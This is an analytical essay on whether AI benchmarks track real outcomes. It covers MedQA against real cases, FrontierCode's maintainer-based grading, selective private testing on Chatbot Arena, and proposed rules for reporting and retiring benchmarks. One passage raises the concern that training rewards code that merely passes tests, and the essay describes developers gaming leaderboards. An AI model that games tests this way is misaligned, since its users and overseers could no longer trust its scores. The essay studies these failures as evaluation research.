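Medical benchmarks suit outcome studies because hospitals already record doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues examined MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient, and the correct answer is usually a drug or a diagnosis. They matched each question with ten real cases where a doctor at a large medical centre had listed the correct answer under "Assessment and Plan" in the notes. They tested whether models that answered the question correctly also got the matching cases right.

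The table shows their results for seven models. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming every question counts equally.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if MedQA answer was right | Real cases, if MedQA answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
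| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Every model did worse on the real cases than on MedQA. Alaa and colleagues describe a "modest correlation" between the two scores, but the correlation across these seven models is −0.06. Seven models are too few to prove that MedQA is useless for ranking models, since the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73. GPT-4 also often gave no answer to the real notes, and without it the correlation is 0.18.

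The researchers also argue that a correct MedQA answer is a poor predictor of success on the matching cases, because accuracy on those cases is only slightly higher than on all cases. But the overall figure already includes the cases with correct MedQA answers. The last two columns compare right with wrong answers, and the difference is much larger for most of the models. JSL MedLlama, for instance, got 49 percent of the real cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 18 percent when it had not. MedQA therefore helped predict which topics a given model could handle, even though it didn't show which model would do best with real patients.

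The drop on real cases has several possible causes. MedQA supplies answer options, and the models' accuracy fell when the researchers added more options. Real notes also contain many irrelevant details, and MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than real practice does. Part of the drop may come from scoring models against the recorded decision, since a second doctor reading the same notes would not always agree with it. A baseline like METR's would measure how often a second doctor does agree.

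The models in that study are old, but the same problem appears in newer work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes two conflicting results. One study found that leading general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. In another, physicians from the relevant specialties graded answers to questions that had come up during patient care, and a specialised tool scored highest. The questions in the second study are closer to clinical use than exam questions are, but the physicians' grades don't show whether patients did better.

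*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites several studies that found a large gap between models' performance in evaluation and in deployment. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions rather than badly designed tests. One such assumption might be that the model receives one clear and complete question, while a real patient leaves out details and adds them several messages later. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by making the benchmark more realistic, but they need patient data to test whether a good score leads to better health.

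### Putting the outcome into the grader

Since METR's maintainers rejected patches for reasons the tests didn't cover, benchmark builders could add those reasons to the grader. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried this with FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that has any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

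Some criteria are ordinary unit tests. Another runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. If a valid solution uses different function names than the tests do, a language model adapts the tests, which should prevent faults like the one in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task. A language model also judges code quality. Before a task is accepted, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then checks that an unusual but valid one passes.

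Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55 percent more projects and has 43 percent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug also exists in similar code that the instructions don't mention. Among the eight models Cognition compares on both versions, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, scoring 54.6 percent on version 1.1 and 45.5 percent on version 2.0.

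FrontierCode is probably a better guide to mergeable code than unit tests alone, but its list of criteria is still only a prediction of what maintainers would do. For example, one published task is to add a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function could separate the lines. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed this afterwards. METR's maintainers, after all, asked for changes to about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

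The best check would be to repeat METR's study with patches that pass and fail FrontierCode, using maintainers who did not write the criteria. Cognition could also grade the human patches that projects merged. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the merged code. If many merged patches fail, FrontierCode's criteria are stricter than those maintainers apply, and its scores understate how much of a model's work maintainers would accept.

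The AI graders also need to be checked against experts. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, compared two kinds of grader with physicians. Scores from a grader that followed detailed criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language model that judged each answer as a whole and tended to favour long ones. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), the correlations between an AI judge and physicians on one dataset ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AI graders evidently vary a lot in quality, so a good result for one doesn't show that another is reliable.

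Outsiders can't do most of this checking because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent reproduction. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they apply the same figure to misclassification errors, which would also include good patches that the grader rejects.

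Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's new coding model with a score of 50.0 percent on version 1.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9 percent and fell from third to sixth of the eight models, so the new version doesn't seem designed to favor Cognition's model. SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built it, on version 1.1 and 6.2 points ahead on version 2.0. The gain from Cognition's training therefore carried over to the new tasks, which suggests that Cognition hadn't tuned SWE-2 to the older version.

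### Why outcome studies go out of date

METR's adjusted averages imply that maintainers found 58 percent of passing patches acceptable. There is no good reason to assume that this share has stayed the same. It could have risen because developers now train models to write cleaner code, or fallen because training rewards whatever passes the tests. If it has not changed, an Anthropic model's score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified would mean acceptable patches for about 54 percent of the issues.

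FrontierCode scores suggest that code quality has improved quickly. The best score on its 100 hardest tasks was 34.3 percent in June 2026, and by October the best score on the corresponding part of version 1.1 was 54.6 percent, though the two versions aren't strictly comparable. The newest model in METR's study is from 2025, so applying the study's 24-point gap to current models would require new evidence. The medical results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 are even less likely to hold for current models.

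The outcome can also change. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. Researchers who repeat the study could include some of the old patches in each new round. If maintainers accept fewer of these than before, their standards have risen, and the researchers can account for this when judging newer models.

### From scores to forecasts

Forecasters often want to predict outcomes further from the test than a merge decision, such as how much faster programmers will work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI. Many people had expected a speed-up because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified. METR (2025) then compared test results with manual review on 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial, and suggested that automatic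 scoring contributed to the mismatch between benchmark scores and the trial's result. A patch that passes the tests but needs an hour of corrections may save no time.

A high score can therefore fail to produce the expected effect. The patch may be unacceptable, reviewing it may take too long, or the developer may have been able to write it quickly anyway. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence. Field experiments measure the final effect directly, but Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that it is hard to attribute that effect to one model.

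Costa examined whether public data can support forecasts that extend a capability trend to a future date. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed systems have no public estimate of training compute, and none of the open ones has a time horizon. A curve through seven systems can't show whether more computing power, better data or a different harness caused the improvement, even if the curve looks smooth.

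A change in how systems are tested can look like progress, as with Epoch AI's harness upgrade. METR has revised the tasks behind its time horizons, and Costa compared the old and new results for seven systems. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21 (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39), so an eightfold increase on the old version would correspond to about a twelvefold increase on the new one.

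METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, so any fault in its tasks could affect all 52. Costa recommends that forecasters state the benchmark version, harness and token budget, explain how they linked different versions, and test their method on past data before using it to predict a date.

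## Why researchers build new benchmarks more often than they check old ones

Studies like METR's, in which maintainers reviewed hundreds of patches to validate one benchmark, are much rarer than new benchmarks. In *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren counts only four papers with new datasets and ten with new benchmarks among the 1,903 that NeurIPS accepted in 2021. Vanschoren argued that researchers had very little incentive to create good datasets. NeurIPS opened a track for such work that year to provide an incentive, and Vanschoren is now one of its chairs. According to NeurIPS, submissions to the track doubled every year until 2024, when there were 1,820, and reached 1,995 in 2025.

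In 2025, 84 percent of the papers the track accepted introduced new datasets. The other 16 percent included papers on tools and methods as well as any that only checked existing datasets. Some of the track's growth reflects the growth of the field. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions grew tenfold in less than ten years, or at least 26 percent a year on average. The track grew much faster than that until 2024 and more slowly afterwards.

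### Academics

The usual explanation is that researchers gain publications and citations from creating a new dataset but little from checking an old one. Schaeffer and colleagues collected examples of this, including a critique in *Distill*, a respected but less visible journal, that has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticises. In another case, a researcher discovered that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival method. The researcher announced this on Twitter but never published it, saying that the research community would not value such a paper.

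Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence. The 2 percent figure is measured, but from a single pair of papers, and a short reply would normally attract fewer citations than the original. A fairer test would compare citations of audits and new benchmarks from the same year and conference. Critical work can also do well. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticizes one of the best-known AI rankings.

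Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking is Broken* that machine learning researchers regard work on datasets as less prestigious than work on models. They use this to explain poor documentation, but it can't explain why researchers build benchmarks instead of checking them, because low prestige would discourage both.

When NeurIPS surveyed its reviewers in 2025, 11 percent said they had judged a new dataset from the paper alone, without inspecting the data. Only 155 of 2,680 reviewers replied, and if the more conscientious ones were more likely to answer, the true share is higher.

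### Model developers

Developers want favourable comparisons when they launch a model. Eleven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, released 139 models in 2025 and highlighted about 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

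Developers may have chosen the tests on which their models looked best, but this pattern could have other causes. A company that launches an image model needs different tests from one that launches a coding agent, and a benchmark published in November has little time to spread. The counts also leave out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report less flattering scores. Showing that developers select tests by result would require the scores they chose not to publish.

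The variety of benchmarks that developers report makes checking harder. If only one developer reports a benchmark, there are no rival scores to compare, and outsiders have little reason to spend weeks auditing it. Companies also write many of the tests. Of the people who wrote highlighted benchmarks from 2025, 49.3 percent worked in industry and 33.0 percent at universities. Some of these companies don't build models but sell data or evaluation services to companies that do.

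### Benchmark owners and funders

A benchmark's owner gains reputation when others adopt it and may lose reputation when others find faults in it. Some owners also have revenue at stake. Scale AI sells training data to companies whose models it ranks, and Cognition's own model competes on its benchmark, FrontierCode. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts both Scale AI and the organisers of public voting sites as private evaluators, because each hides at least part of its evaluation process.

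These interests are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they lead owners to suppress faults. Individual cases support both views. Epoch AI published its finding that 42 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems needed corrections, even though this was bad publicity. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, reportedly never answered someone who told them about unsolvable tasks.

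The evidence on funders is weakest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a loop in which investors fund developers with high scores, which makes high scores more valuable. They simulated six developers, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. The loop is one of the simulation's rules, so the simulation can explore the loop's consequences but can't show that real investors behave this way. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, one of which is that private tests usually narrow the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction but widen it for a few benchmarks.

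### What it costs to run the tests

Checking agent benchmarks is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is less than two dollars per run, but some benchmarks cost far more than others:

| Benchmark | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|
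| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 coding issues) | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | about $9,500 |

Some earlier benchmarks were also expensive. HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 language models in 2022, cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model, compared with $4,400 for the agent leaderboard. Researchers later cut HELM's computing needs by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking, while the best comparable method for agents achieves a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. A shortened HELM might therefore cost $1,000, but a shortened agent leaderboard would still cost more than $11,000.

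Hugging Face estimates that a statistically credible version of the agent leaderboard would need eight runs of everything and would cost about $320,000. Whether eight runs are necessary depends on the claim. Extra runs help only a little when estimating an average score, as shown earlier, but much more when testing whether an agent is dependable. On tau-bench, performance can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60 percent chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on only $0.6^8$, or less than 2 percent, of tasks. The agent must therefore solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, which a single run can't show.

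University groups and journalists may not be able to afford such tests, so developers could be the only ones able to check their own agents. But cost doesn't explain why so few people check answer keys or reanalyse existing results, since that work needs few or no new runs and writing a good benchmark is expensive too.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting is hard to study because the unreported scores are missing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a way to examine it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

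$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52 percent.

Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified ten anonymous variants from Google, in addition to the 27 from Meta mentioned earlier. A developer could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest score will probably be too high, because the developer has picked the luckiest result.

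To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is within the margin of error. It is, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, but that error is also why picking the higher score inflates the result. With errors of that size, the better of two identical entries would score about 6 points above the model's true score on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points above.

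The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation and contradict each other. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another about 50 points from twenty, although more variants should mean a larger gain. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

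New votes remove luck, but not real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to use the site to find their best model. But a rival with only one attempt doesn't get the same chance, and a variant may win just because it suits the site's voters. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies on Twitter ignored this. He argued that publishing only the winner encourages developers to game the ranking and hides useful information about the other variants.

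Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. One is mostly about which models to call open. LMArena says open models account for 40.9 percent of activity on the site and rejects a figure of 8.8 percent. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 percent of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent to models whose developers release only the weights, for a total of 38.6 percent.

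"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that training a model on data from LMArena's site more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and doesn't represent human votes. ArenaHard scores normally agree closely with the site's ranking, but they might not for a model trained on the site's data. The experiment is good evidence that such data helps on similar prompts, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise a model's ranking.

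Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on LMArena, and they disclose this. They also submitted four private variants as part of the study. LMArena says it tested nine private Cohere models, including vision models, which is more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. It also says any developer may submit as many models as the site can handle.

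Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at once. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. That would reduce the effect of luck in the most extreme cases, but the other variants' scores would stay hidden.

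### The timing of OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, and released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week, as The Stack reported. This meant OpenAI told customers to disregard a popular coding test just as they were about to compare its new model with others. OpenAI had a reason to prefer other tests, because its coding agent overtook Anthropic's when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE.

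The timing doesn't show that the audit was wrong or that OpenAI delayed it for effect. A company reviews its benchmarks when it prepares a launch, so it may well discover faults then. The audit also embarrassed OpenAI by reversing its recommendation from five months earlier. More importantly, Gabor and Datacurve had already reported serious faults in random samples of tasks. Datacurve sells a competing benchmark, but Gabor's examples were public, so anyone could compare them with the tests.

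A company can mislead people with accurate audits if it examines only the tests it does badly on, or publishes only the audits that help it. OpenAI's record is less one-sided than that, since it also criticised SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create. Readers could judge audits more easily if companies announced them before knowing the results and published every model's score with and without the faulty items.

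### The case for building new tests

Researchers have some good reasons to prefer new benchmarks. Once models have been trained on published questions, an audit can't undo it. The best models also come to score too high for an old test to separate them, and a test of short answers can't measure an agent that works for hours. Bean and colleagues are wary of benchmarks that reuse older datasets, which may carry over old faults or suit a different purpose.

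Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, give a mathematical argument for renewal. They imagine an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, a developer who wants a high score has no reason to improve at anything else. Drawing tasks at random from a hidden list gives the developer a reason to improve more broadly, but each round reveals more of the list. Under their assumptions, the resulting loss to society after $t$ rounds is at most

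$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks per round, $N$ is the number of tasks that exist, and $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. With 1,000 tasks and ten per round, the limit is about $0.36B$ after ten rounds. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula stops being informative after about 33 rounds. It describes how bad things could get, not how quickly real developers adapt.

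The remedy in this theory is to keep adding kinds of tasks that the evaluator had overlooked. Fresh questions of the same kind are not enough, because the developer can still specialise in them. To find out what is missing, the evaluator needs feedback from outside the test, such as user complaints or the outcome studies described earlier. New benchmarks therefore make some checks unnecessary and others more important. Building a new benchmark can also be a way to check an old one, as when researchers wrote GSM1k to test the scores on GSM8K.

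### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt suggests instead that researchers rarely checked benchmarks because, for a long time, they hardly needed to. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which previews his book, he accepts the usual complaints about gaming, bias and the treatment of annotators. But he thinks critics have neglected the scientific question of why benchmarks still helped the field progress.

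Hardt's answer is the pattern already seen with ImageNet, where model rankings held on new data even though scores didn't. Researchers tested this further by training the main image models of the 2010s from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that differs from ImageNet in nearly everything except size. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Researchers could therefore take benchmarks for granted without working out the theory, which Hardt attributes mostly to "sheer luck."

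Hardt doubts that this luck will continue with language models. Researchers no longer control the training data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but it requires access that outsiders often lack, and it measures a model's potential more than the performance of the product people use.

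Combining many tests into one ranking can also make the result sensitive to irrelevant changes. Hardt compares the ranking to an election in which each test is a voter, and shows that this sensitivity can increase as the tests become more varied. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular collection of tests can change the order of the leading models. AI judges are not an easy solution either. When the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

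By the time of his October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt regarded benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable. Even a dependable ranking would not show a regulator whether a model is safe enough.

### Rewarding people who check

Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge these papers as strictly as any others, and the researchers being criticised would take part in the review. At present, a blog post that refutes a flawed paper lacks the authority that peer review gives the paper, so the researchers it criticises can often ignore it until people lose interest. However, the track could attract personal feuds, and it would need expert reviewers, who are already scarce.

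For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its benchmark track "Evaluations & Datasets" and says it now explicitly invites audits, reproductions and negative results. A submission doesn't have to introduce a dataset or beat an earlier result. The conference also adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small experiment in 2018, as an official track, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* calls a first for the challenge. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The share of accepted papers that check existing benchmarks, and how often people cite those papers, will be a better measure of its success than the number of submissions.

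Other projects try to reduce the work of checking. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* gives coding agents instructions for reproducing the main claims of every paper at that year's ICML, another large conference. Even if the agents succeed, somebody still has to check their reports.

Companies already pay for audits. OpenAI hired experienced engineers for both of its reviews, but it also decided what they examined and when to publish. Independent auditors have a similar problem if the company they examine pays them. Dave and colleagues mention proposed minimum conditions for outside evaluators, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when to withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a shared exam system in which outside validators write and review secret questions, earn a reputation for good work, and publish the questions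 after use. Developers would pay only for computing. A prototype exists, but PeerBench still has to attract enough skilled validators and stop them from colluding with developers.

Funding for maintenance is the least developed of these ideas. Epoch AI and the Terminal-Bench team have repaired their own benchmarks, but a university team may have no budget left once its paper is out. A funder could reserve part of each grant for outside review. Each FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours to write, so paying an outsider to review each one for two hours would add about 5 percent to the hours of work.

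## Rules for reporting, correcting and retiring benchmarks

Checking a benchmark is much easier if the people who built and ran it wrote down what they did. Mavrin had to work out from logs which tools OpenAI had given gpt-oss. OpenAI never published the full list of the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders can't recalculate scores with those problems excluded. Several groups have proposed rules, most of them voluntary, for what to report, how to correct a benchmark and when to stop using it.

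### Designing and documenting a benchmark

Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from their review of 445 benchmarks and tried them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Defined, but it mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning, and nobody measured how much each matters |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Slips in arithmetic can hide good reasoning, so models could answer with a formula that the grader works out |
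| Choose representative items | Writers started from varied prompts; reworded versions of the questions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, because the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs a canary string and some hidden items |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, several runs, standard deviations reported |
| Analyse the errors models make | Not done |
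| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it improves on older collections, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

This assessment omits the wrong answers in GSM8K's key, although other researchers have found about 5 percent of its questions invalid. The full checklist includes verifying every item, but someone who reads only the benchmark's paper can't tell how well its builders did this. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every point. They suggest that builders publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each point they skipped.

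*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides an earlier and longer list, with 46 criteria for a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The researchers scored 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and set up a website for adding more benchmarks. Most of the 24 did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

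Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 points reasonably good, but an average can hide serious gaps. A benchmark could get full marks on eight of the 11 implementation criteria, score zero on replication scripts, uncertainty estimates and contamination checks, and still average 10.9.

### A shared format for results

Two evaluators reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B model because they used different evaluation harnesses. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Every Eval Ever* to explain their shared format for evaluation results, which comes with a public database. The project grew out of a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

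A simplified record of the higher score might look like this. The model, harness and score come from the example, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | What it contains | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Version of the format | 0.2.2 |
| `evaluation_id` | A unique name for the run | mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1777852800 |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When somebody created the record, in seconds since 1970 | 1777852800 (4 May 2026) |
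| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran | Blank |
| `source_metadata` | Whether the score comes from a document or the contributor's own run, and who did the evaluation | Document; third party |
| `eval_library` | The harness and its version | HELM; version unknown |
| `model_info` | The model, its developer and where it ran | meta/llama-65b; platform unknown |
| `evaluation_results` | Benchmark, metric, score, uncertainty and settings such as temperature | MMLU; accuracy, higher is better; 63.7; settings unknown |
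| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to a file with the result for every item | Blank |

The record for the lower score would name a different harness, so readers could see the likely reason the scores differ. Contributors can leave many fields blank, because requiring them would exclude most existing results.

The optional item file holds each question, the reference answer, the model's output and its score. Researchers can use it to make paired comparisons or to rescore old answers after someone corrects the answer key. Batzner and colleagues used such files to compare official HELM results with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were all empty and had scored zero, but the total score alone would have made the model look weak.

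The database contains about 230,000 results, but they are poorly documented. More than 98 percent lack the name of the platform that ran the model. Even with the 31 source formats weighted equally, only 23 percent of results include the temperature. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so the stated total of 22,235 models is too high. About 71 percent of the results come from alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. The database is therefore good evidence that volunteers can collect scores in one format, but not that developers have started to report them that way.

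### Guidance for evaluators and model reports

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guidance largely on AI 800-2, and linked to the draft version. It also took several points almost word for word from the checklist by Bean and colleagues. Its advice on fair comparisons is more specific than most. The network advises evaluators to grade all models the same way, but allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also advises evaluators who adjust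 a prompt over several runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The network also advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. This check would probably have exposed the faulty scorer for LegalBench's tax questions, but it would miss a wrong answer key if the human graders used it too.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish with new models. It lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. Under these criteria, developers should, for example, describe the grader, give an example question and say which result would rule out a dangerous ability. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

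Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write it, though they invited the companies to challenge their verdicts. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

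One of their cases shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

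Google's report included no human scores for comparison, so Reed and colleagues added some. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close on the rest. However, Reed and colleagues point out that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

### Correcting a published benchmark

A correction can look like progress if people compare scores from different versions of a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on the original test and 76 percent on a version with a corrected answer key. A newer model scores 78 percent on the corrected version. It appears to be 8 points better than the older model's original score, but the difference on the same version is 2 points. Publishing old and new scores side by side prevents this mistake. Cognition did this for eight models when it released FrontierCode 2.0.

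A public log of errors lets readers judge each correction. Zhang's list of corrections, which gives evidence for nearly every one, is a good model. Epoch AI logs changes to its own set-up for SWE-bench Verified, with the date and expected effect of each. It logged four changes in February and March 2026 and expected only the harness upgrade described earlier to affect existing scores.

Even people who look only at the top of the page will see Epoch AI's "Flawed" label, but it doesn't indicate how serious the flaws are. The page gives an estimated error rate further down, though OpenAI's audit implies a higher one.

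In the Every Eval Ever database, nobody may overwrite a record. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a note explaining the retraction. Researchers can therefore still reproduce earlier analyses. The project had not yet had a dispute over its data when it published these rules, so they are untested.

The strictest proposal is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", from Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra, who also contributed to Every Eval Ever, wants every published score to come with:

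- the results of manual reviews, including which items the reviewers removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
- the steps taken to limit leaks, and the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

OpenAI's two audits fall short of this because OpenAI published its findings without a verdict for each task. With those verdicts, anyone could rescore models on the 418 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI did not find faulty, and check whether one model still outscores another. The new scores would need a caveat, because the audit did not cover 362 of those 418 problems.

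### Retiring a benchmark

Reuel and colleagues describe retirement as the last stage of a benchmark's life, in which the owner announces a plan, archives the data and code, and marks the benchmark as retired. None of their 46 criteria covers this stage, because the researchers scored only benchmarks still in use.

Owners could set the conditions for retirement when they launch a benchmark. Otherwise, when a company drops a test, people will suspect it did so because its own model does badly on it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for GSM1k by announcing in advance what would trigger the release of its questions.

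The right response depends on what has gone wrong with the benchmark. If it no longer distinguishes the leading models, its owner can stop ranking them but keep the test to catch new models that have got worse. If an audit finds too many faulty items, the owner can suspend the benchmark and repair it. If models can recite the items, repairs won't help and the owner needs new items. Any exact threshold, such as 10 percent faulty items, will be somewhat arbitrary, but it is harder to manipulate if people agree on it before they see the scores.

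Retiring a benchmark also interrupts comparisons over time. When SWE-Bench Pro came out, the best models solved about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified but only 23 percent of the new benchmark. Evaluators can connect two tests by running the same models on both. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent on the old test and 20, 35 and 50 percent on the new one. Each 10 points on the old test then correspond to 15 on the new one, so a later model that scores 65 percent on the new test would have scored about 90 percent on the old one.

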